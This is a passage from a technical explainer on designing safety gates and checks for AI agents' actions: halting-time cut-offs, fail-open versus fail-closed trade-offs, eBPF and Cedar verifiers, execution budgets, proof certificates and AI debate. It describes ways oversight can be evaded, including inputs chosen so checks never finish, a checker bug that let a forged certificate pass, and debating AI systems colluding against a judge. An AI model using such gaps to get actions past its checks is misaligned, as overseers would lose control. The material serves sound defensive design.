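Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, prove that for any acceptable error $2^{-k}$, one can compute a cut-off after which the chance that a program will still halt is at most $2^{-k}$. Their proof assumes a computable probability distribution over running times. For their example distribution, waiting $k$ steps plus a constant is enough, so 20 steps plus the constant bring the chance below one in a million. The wait is short because this distribution makes long running times extremely rare. Calude and Stay defend the assumption by arguing that a program that runs for a very long time can halt only at times with unusually short descriptions, and that such times are rare.

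Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, turn this argument about short descriptions into a cut-off and show that it can't be made much smaller. Calude and Dumitrescu (2018), in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem*, call the resulting times very large and go back to choosing a distribution of running times. Two years later, they replaced the chosen distribution with a sample, because the choice was subjective and hard to justify. The method of Calude and Dumitrescu (2020), in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, works as follows:

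1. Choose an acceptable error $\varepsilon$, a smaller precision $\lambda$ and a confidence level $1-\delta$.
2. Draw $N = \ln(1/\delta)/(2\lambda^2)$ programs at random from those that halt, run each to the end and record how long it takes. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality.
3. Sort the running times, and use the one at position $N(1-\varepsilon+\lambda)$ as the cut-off $T$.
4. Run the program in question for $T$ steps. If it hasn't halted by then, declare that it never will.

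With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, $\lambda = 0.001$ and 99 per cent confidence, the sample must contain about 2.3 million programs. $T$ is the time by which 99.6 per cent of the sample has halted. We can then be 99 per cent confident that at most 0.5 per cent of all halting programs run longer than $T$. A smaller sample quickly weakens the guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and a million programs, the confidence is only 39 per cent, which Calude and Dumitrescu call unacceptable.

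The 0.5 per cent is a share of the programs that halt, but the user wants to know what share of the programs still running at the cut-off will halt. Suppose 990,000 out of a million programs halt and 10,000 don't. At time $T$, up to 4,950 of the halting programs are still running, and so are all 10,000 that never halt. The verdict "never halts" could be wrong for 33 per cent of the programs that receive it. Applying the 0.5 per cent to the programs still running is the same mistake as applying the average rate to the 238 unfinished requests.

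Calude and Dumitrescu describe the cut-off as reasonably small, but their numerical examples give sample sizes and positions in the sorted list, but no running times. The running time at position 2,293,400 could be enormous. They also suggest a version for people with limited time, which collects the programs that halt within a fixed period. This sample leaves out the slow programs, whose share the cut-off is supposed to limit. An engineer who sets a timeout from a log of completed checks makes the same error, because the log leaves out every check that ran out of time.

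Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2016), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, show how much depends on the assumed distribution. They count all programs up to a given length equally and make no assumption about running times. The programming language must be one in which programs are never more than a constant longer than in any other language. They prove two limits:

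- For every algorithm that tries to predict halting, the share of programs on which it fails stays above some positive number as programs get longer.
- The time until all but a fraction $2^{-k}$ of programs have either halted or will never halt grows with $k$ roughly as fast as the busy beaver function.

The busy beaver function gives the longest running time of any halting program up to a certain length. It grows faster than any function a program can compute, so no formula can give the cut-off for every $k$. Calude and Stay can still compute a cut-off because they assume a computable distribution. The sampling method is also consistent with this limit because it runs even the slow programs in its sample to the end, which may take an extremely long time.

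A result about "most programs" may also depend on a technical detail of the machine model that has nothing to do with the programs an agent writes. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2005) proves that an algorithm can decide halting for almost all Turing machines. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, the proof works for machines whose tape has an end on one side, because most of these machines soon run off the end. It doesn't work for a tape without ends, for which the question was still open in 2016.

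### When future cases differ from the sample

All these methods assume that future cases resemble the sample or follow the assumed distribution. This assumption can fail without any bad intent, for example when a new version of a coding agent writes longer scripts, a customer starts storing millions of files instead of thousands, or an update makes the checker slower on one type of loop. After any such change, the designer needs a new sample.

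Anyone who can choose the inputs may be able to choose ones on which the check does not finish, and a sample of ordinary cases is no guide to how often this will happen. Where someone could realistically do this, the 16.8 per cent in the example is not an upper limit, and a statistical bound does not justify letting the gate fail open.

The best argument for failing closed is that its safety doesn't depend on where the requests come from. If the gate admits only requests that a sound checker has proved safe, a change in the requests can make it block more safe ones, but can't make it admit an unsafe one.

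### Small risks over many steps

An agent may take thousands of steps in one job. If each step has an independent probability $q$ of a miss, meaning an unsafe action that the gate lets through, the probability of at least one miss in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.1$ per cent and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives the 63 per cent risk of collision from the shield example. If the drive's owner accepts a total risk of 1 per cent for the job, $q$ must be no more than about 0.001 per cent. To support that figure with a sample, someone would have to examine about 300,000 steps without finding a miss.

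In the example with 10,000 requests, failing open lets through 40 unsafe requests, or 0.4 per cent of the total. An agent that makes 100 such requests has a 33 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe request through, and one that makes 1,000 has a 98 per cent chance.

The steps of one job are rarely independent. If the gate has a single blind spot and the agent repeats the same command 1,000 times, either all the commands fall into the blind spot or none do, and the total risk stays at 0.1 per cent. At the other extreme, the risks could add up to 100 per cent. The total is never more than $nq$, however the steps depend on each other, so $nq$ is a safe figure to plan with. When $nq$ is small, it is also close to the exact result for independent steps.

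If losses add up, the rule $p < C/(C+L)$ minimises the average loss per decision, so it needs no correction for the number of steps. The owner also needs a limit on the total risk if a single miss, such as publishing a customer database, would be irreversible.

### The case against always failing closed

False blocks accumulate too. If the gate blocks 2 per cent of safe steps, a job of 50 safe steps has only a 36 per cent chance of finishing without a block, and a job of 1,000 has a chance of about two in a billion. A gate that seems only slightly strict on single requests can therefore make long jobs impossible without human help. In that case, $C$ should include the cost of the whole interrupted job.

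The share of cases a checker can settle also depends on the requirement. In a test on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, Pérez-Acle's sound methods settled 98.2 per cent of cases for the forbidden action but only 42.6 per cent for confidentiality, excluding programs whose true status was unknown. Failing closed would cause little inconvenience for the first requirement but would block most of these programs for the second.

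People may respond to frequent blocks by switching the check off. Suppose only one request in 10,000 is unsafe and the finishing rates are the same as before. In 10,000 requests, failing closed then blocks about 200 safe ones and on average 0.4 unsafe ones, which is 500 needless blocks for every useful one. With $L = 1{,}000C$, the expected loss is about $200C$ for failing closed, $400C$ for failing open and $1{,}000C$ for having no check. Failing closed is still best if everyone accepts it. But if there is more than a 25 per cent chance that it leads the owner to switch the check off, failing open has the lower expected loss.

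Stopping is itself dangerous for some systems, such as a program that adjusts a patient's ventilator. Suppose that blocking a safe adjustment does a quarter as much harm as making an unsafe one, so that $L = 4C$. The threshold is then 20 per cent, and an adjustment with a 16.8 per cent probability of being unsafe should go ahead. If blocking an unsafe adjustment does as much harm as making it, because the patient urgently needs some change, then $B = L$ and the threshold rises to 100 per cent, so blocking is never the better choice. Such a system therefore needs a third option, such as a verified fallback controller.

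A gate can also use different policies for different actions. Listing the files in a folder may have an $L$ of $2C$, which gives a threshold of 33 per cent, while deleting them may have an $L$ of $1{,}000C$. The gate could fail open for listing and fail closed for deleting. The designer must estimate $p$ separately for each type of action, because the checker may finish much more often on some types than on others.

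### Conditions for relying on an unfinished check

Before letting a system act on "unknown", the designer should be able to confirm all of the following:

1. The system records why each check did not finish, and keeps outages separate from timeouts.
2. The estimate of $p$ comes from unfinished cases of the same type of action, and any case that nobody could settle counts as unsafe.
3. The upper confidence limit for $p$, not just the estimate, is below $C/(C+L)$ for every plausible value of $C$ and $L$.
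4. The risk per step, multiplied by the largest number of steps in a job, stays within the total risk that the owner accepts.
5. Nobody who would benefit from getting an unsafe action through can choose or influence the inputs.
6. The agent, the checker, the budget and the kind of requests have not changed since the sample.

If any of these fails, the system should block the action or use its fallback. If blocking is dangerous and there is no fallback, the system isn't ready to run without supervision.

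## How can a check keep its guarantee within a fixed budget?

Few systems will meet all the conditions for acting on "unknown", so it is better to design a gate that rarely has to. The designer can restrict which programs an agent may submit, stop the program itself at a limit, require the agent to supply a proof that is quick to check, or replace the requirement with one that can be checked from a short record. Each design can keep a sound guarantee within a fixed budget, but each has drawbacks.

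### Admitting only programs that can be checked

A gate doesn't have to judge every program correctly. The owner of the shared drive needs some scripts to run, such as those that rename files, and may not mind if the gate refuses an unusual script that happens to be safe. Pérez-Acle turns this into an admission theorem. Let $P$ be the set of safe programs, $O$ the programs that the gate must admit, and $A$ the programs that it does admit. The gate does its job if

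$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

A gate that always reaches a decision can achieve this exactly when some decidable set $A$ satisfies the condition. A set is decidable if some procedure always finishes and correctly determines whether a program belongs to it. Given such a set, the gate runs the procedure and admits only the programs in $A$. Conversely, if a gate always reaches a decision, the set of programs it admits is decidable, because the gate itself is such a procedure.

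Whether a suitable $A$ exists depends on $O$. If the owner needs the gate to admit every safe program, $A$ must equal $P$, which no procedure can decide. But if the owner needs only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, the gate can recognise them from their text.

Pérez-Acle tested very simple lists on small models with a fixed number of states. The list for the forbidden action admitted only models in which the action does not appear anywhere. It never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell as the models grew. The list for confidentiality, which admitted only models that publish nothing, did worse.

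| Requirement | Compliant models admitted, 3 states | Compliant models admitted, 5 states |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Output never depends on the secret | 35.3% | 10.9% |

These losses come from the crude lists, because a program can classify finite models exactly. A better list would admit more, but the gate would need more time to check it.

If a gate admits every program that any given sound verifier verifies within a step limit and refuses all others, the admitted programs form a decidable set. The owner still has to find out whether that set includes the programs that must run.

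### The Linux eBPF verifier

eBPF is a Linux feature that lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there could compromise the whole machine, so the kernel checks each one before running it:

1. The verifier follows the program one instruction at a time. For each register, a storage slot for one number, it tracks which values are possible, using ranges and patterns of known bits.
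2. At a branch, it narrows these values to fit each outcome and follows both paths, unless it can rule one out.
3. If a path reaches a state that an earlier check already covers, the verifier drops that path.
4. If every path passes, the kernel admits the program. If the verifier reaches its limit first, the kernel rejects it.

The limit applies to the total number of instructions the verifier inspects across all paths. According to eBPF Docs, it was 128,000 until Linux 5.2 and has been one million since. In *bpf*, the message that accompanied the change, Starovoitov (2019) reports that the verifier processes a million instructions in a tenth of a second on a typical machine. Before the verifier became faster, a specially written program could make it run for several seconds.

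A short program can reach this limit. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, tested one program with a three-instruction loop set to repeat 350,000 times and another with a series of 18 branches, which gave 262,144 possible paths. The verifier rejected both programs for exceeding the limit, although execution could never reach the loop or the branches. It had missed a contradiction in its records, such as a range that limits a number to at most 10 when its known bits make it 15. With an added check for such contradictions, the verifier accepted both programs after ten instructions.

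The added check made verification 1.48 per cent slower on average and changed no verdict on 5,563 program configurations from the kernel's tests and from Cilium, a widely used networking system. Programs like the two in the experiment therefore seem rare in these collections. But Vishwanathan and colleagues also describe an outage linked to the same kind of contradiction. After a machine restarted, the verifier rejected valid networking programs, which took down the connections of an entire cluster. In the admission theorem's terms, a program in $O$ was missing from $A$.

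Usually the consequence is less serious, and developers rewrite safe code until it passes. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made to safe programs after the verifier rejected them. In 27 of these, developers split a program that exceeded the verifier's limits into smaller ones. Compiler settings can also lead to rejection. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct program of two short functions that the verifier rejects when the compiler's optimisations are off, because the verifier can't tell from the compiled code that a value is a valid pointer.

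The guarantee also depends on the verifier's own code. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected 2,766 vulnerabilities in eBPF, including 520 in the verifier. Most of the records come from commits that fixed a bug, so the counts depend on how developers document repairs. Not every verifier bug lets an unsafe program in. They analysed 642 cases in more detail and traced 114 to the verifier, 21 of which concerned how it merges, drops or patches program states. Dropping paths helps the verifier stay within its budget, but a mistake there can leave an unsafe path unchecked.

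### Cedar and tool calls

Designers can also restrict a language so that every check ends on its own. Cedar, an open-source AWS language for access rules, has no loops or recursion. Each request states who wants to perform which action on which resource, with context such as the time. A policy permits or forbids the requests that match it. Cedar refuses a request if no policy permits it or if any policy forbids it.

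Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, uses Cedar in a gateway between agents and their tools. On the shared drive, a policy could permit the `delete_file` tool only for files in the "drafts" folder. The gateway then applies this rule to every deletion request it receives, whatever the agent's reasoning.

The rule doesn't help if the agent also has a `run_script` tool. Cedar can check that call's arguments, but it doesn't analyse what the script will do. It also keeps no record of earlier calls, so a limit of ten deletions per job works only if the application counts the deletions and supplies the count with each request.

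Cedar also skips any policy whose evaluation causes an error. If that policy was meant to forbid the call, another policy may allow the call. Cedar's validator finds most such errors before the policies go into use, but it can't rule out others, such as a sum too large for a 64-bit number.

### Stopping the program as well as the check

If an agent needs a general-purpose language, the designer can limit its programs to $T$ steps. Checking the first $T$ steps then covers the whole run if the checker and the sandbox count steps the same way, though the check can take about as much computation as the run.

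Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, limits every transaction with "gas". Each instruction uses a certain amount of gas, and the sender sets a maximum. If the transaction runs out, Ethereum stops it and undoes its changes to the shared ledger, but the sender still pays the fee. A transaction therefore can't run forever or leave the ledger half updated.

A fixed budget prevents some useful programs from finishing. A contract that refunds all its customers in one loop may work for 50 customers but exceed the network's maximum for 50,000. Every attempt then fails, and nobody gets a refund unless the contract has another way to pay. If one contract calls another and only the inner call runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes only the inner call's changes. The outer contract can continue, so its programmer has to handle the failure.

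The fuel limit in Wasmtime, the WebAssembly sandbox, stops a program but has no ledger to restore. If the program has changed files through functions that the sandbox provides, those changes remain. These functions may also do a lot of work without using fuel, for example by copying a large file, unless the developer charges for it. The designer of the gate for the shared drive therefore has to arrange the following:

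- **Files:** The script works on a copy, which replaces the original only if the run ends normally. The system must also handle changes that other people made to the original in the meantime.
- **Messages and payments:** The sandbox holds them in a queue until the script finishes, because nobody can reliably recall them later.
- **Other processes:** Anything that the script starts or schedules stays in the same sandbox and stops with it.
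- **Access rights:** Passwords and tokens that the script received expire at the limit.

Undoing everything can waste useful work. The harness by Bhardwaj and colleagues enforces its spending limit during an attempt and keeps part of the money in reserve, so that the agent still writes a handover note when it is forced to stop. With a limit of $10 and a reserve of $1, the agent would stop working at $9 and spend the last dollar on a note listing the files it had moved. In a vehicle, the limit has to trigger a fallback controller instead, as in the Simplex architecture.

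A stated limit may also have no effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six limits in their own work that were declared in a readable place but not enforced. A test should therefore make a program exceed each limit and confirm that the program stops.

### Asking for a certificate

A gate can leave the search for a proof to whoever submits the program. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a certificate, which is a proof that the program meets the requirement. The submitter may spend a day finding this proof, but the gate only has to check it. If the submitter finds no proof, the gate rejects the program.

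The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) adds this to the Linux verifier. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, explain it with a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first piece takes $u$ bytes, where $u$ is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte $u$ and takes at most $800 - u$ bytes, so it always fits. The verifier tracks $u$ and $800 - u$ as two separate numbers, each between 0 and 800. It concludes that the second piece could end at byte 1,600 and would reject the program. With BCF, the following happens instead:

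1. The verifier writes a formula that describes the possible violation: $0 \le u \le 800$ and $u + (800 - u) > 800$.
2. An SMT solver outside the kernel shows that no value of $u$ fits and records its reasoning as a list of small steps. For this program, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes.
3. A checker in the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of rules. If all steps are valid and the last one is a contradiction, the violation is impossible and the verifier continues.

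The kernel has to trust the checker, though not the solver. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker. One rule simplified comparisons of products without checking that the products fit in the available bits. With signed 8-bit numbers, 64 times 2 comes out as −128, so the rule could "prove" a false statement. They used this rule to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted for every formula, including one that is always true. An attacker could have used the certificate to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

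Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution, and that its time and memory grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. Before reading the certificate, Keel sets one budget for time and one for memory. It subtracts from them before any work whose length depends on the input, and it rejects the certificate if either would fall below zero. Running out of budget can therefore block a safe program but can't let an unsafe one through. Keel never ran out of budget in tests on 1,891 certificates.

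Checking is fast enough for use in the kernel. About 98.6 per cent of the certificates took 12 to 13 microseconds with either checker. The rest were larger, with a median size of 5.4 kilobytes, and took a median of 55 microseconds with Keel and 110 with the old checker. The main drawback was the size of the proof needed for the checker itself. The parts that connect its C code to the specification and to the resource limits exceed 65,000 lines.

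### Certificates for neural networks

For a neural network, the certificate for a "violated" verdict is short because it is just the input that causes the violation. A "holds" verdict needs a proof for every subproblem the verifier created by splitting. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, the certificate would be the split at 0 and the lower bound of 0.2 for each half. The checker would confirm both bounds and that the halves cover the whole range.

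Proofs for larger networks can need far more parts. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the size of a proof from the verifier Marabou depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The checker doesn't have to work out where to split, but it still has to check every part. Certificates therefore save less work here than in the eBPF example, where a short argument replaces a long search.

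Verifiers can shorten these proofs by removing facts derived during the search that the proof doesn't need. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) reduced proof size by 37 to 82 per cent and checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. This made verification 7 to 20 per cent slower, which is worthwhile if several people will check the same proof.

Producing proofs also limits the choice of verifier. *PICID* (2025) compares a proof-producing verifier of that name with NeuralSAT, which solved more questions and was faster. PICID produced proofs for more of the "holds" verdicts, and its proofs took much less time to check. The checker had its own time and memory limits, so even a correct proof could remain unconfirmed. On three of the four benchmarks, every proof it finished checking was correct, except for one from a numerically unstable question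 about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

The extra work is worthwhile because verifiers make mistakes, as the false "holds" verdicts in the neural network contest show. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature neural network verifier directly as close to infeasible, whereas researchers have already built a certified proof checker. Marabou's built-in checker does not meet that standard. It uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so rounding can affect the checker as well as the verifier.

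### Debate before a judge with little time

Some claims have no proof that a program can check. Whether a summary of 500 documents is fair, for example, depends on many human judgements. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, study contests between two AI systems before a judge who can examine only a small part of the work. In simplified form, a debate works like this:

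1. One system does the task in small steps and commits to the result of each.
2. The other system points to a step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, using the earlier results on which it depends, and rejects the answer if the step is wrong.

In the basic debate protocol, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task, so the judge may need to check only one step of a 10,000-step task. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task requires, even if its opponent can use vastly more.

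The guarantee relies on strong assumptions. The task must have a known procedure whose steps a judge can check separately, and the judge must be reliable on those steps. If judgements are partly random, small changes in their probabilities must have only a limited effect on the final answer. The opponent must also find and report the error. The judge can accept a wrong answer if the two systems miss the same error or cooperate against the judge.

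In debates that break a question into smaller questions, a dishonest debater can also hide an error so well that finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a protocol that lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent. This guarantee holds only under stability assumptions, which roughly mean that the answer must not depend on tiny differences in the estimated probabilities. Both guarantees are mathematical results, and they don't show that training would produce debaters who play this well.

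### Rewriting the requirement

Pérez-Acle advises that it is sometimes easier to require a visible act than to forbid one forever. The rule "Obtain approval before any write" works like the rule that a car must not move until its self-test has finished, because whichever event comes first settles the verdict. A monitor needs to store only whether approval has been given, and it can block any write attempted before then.

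If a script never asks for approval and never writes, the verdict stays "unknown" unless the rule also sets a deadline. If the rule requires approval within 60 seconds of the start, every run has a verdict within a minute.

The new rule covers much less than "never delete a file outside the folder", because the script can delete anything once it has approval. The owner can narrow this gap by having the reviewer approve an exact list of deletions and having the monitor block all others. This is a prohibition again, but the monitor can enforce it by comparing each command with the list.

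Other requirements lose something too when a finite record has to settle them.

| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | What the new rule no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a file outside the folder | Obtain approval before any write | Everything the script deletes after approval |
| Eventually answer every request | Answer each of the first 100 requests within 30 seconds | Later requests, and answers that are useful but slow |
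| Output never depends on the secret | Close the output channel before reading the secret | Leaks through other channels, such as how long the script keeps running |

The last rule also excludes every program that needs the secret to produce its answer. The approval rule depends heavily on the reviewer. Somebody who gets 200 lists a day may approve them without reading them, and the record will look the same as if they had read each one carefully.

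### Errors that remain in every design

All four designs can perfectly enforce the wrong requirement. For example, the rule "never delete a file outside the folder" allows a script to overwrite a protected file with an empty one, which also destroys the contents. A proof that the script follows the rule would be correct, and a larger budget wouldn't reveal the problem.

Checkers can contain errors even when they finish on time. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates in their own catalogue that could pass work without properly checking it, even though the code had been reviewed. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for sources on its list of genuine ones, so it never examined an invented case that cited an unknown source. A formal proof like Keel's rules out many such errors, but Keel still depends on the eBPF verifier to write the right formula, on accurate models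 of C and the kernel's functions, and on the compiler being correct.

A check also relies on assumptions about the surrounding system. Chen and colleagues attribute 1,851 of their 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities to the runtime, where admitted programs execute, and another 222 to the compiler that translates those programs into machine code. A program can pass a flawless verifier and still run into these bugs. On the shared drive, the check might assume that a folder's name always refers to the same folder. If a colleague moves the protected files into "drafts" while the script is running, the script can delete them with commands that the gate correctly approved under that assumption.
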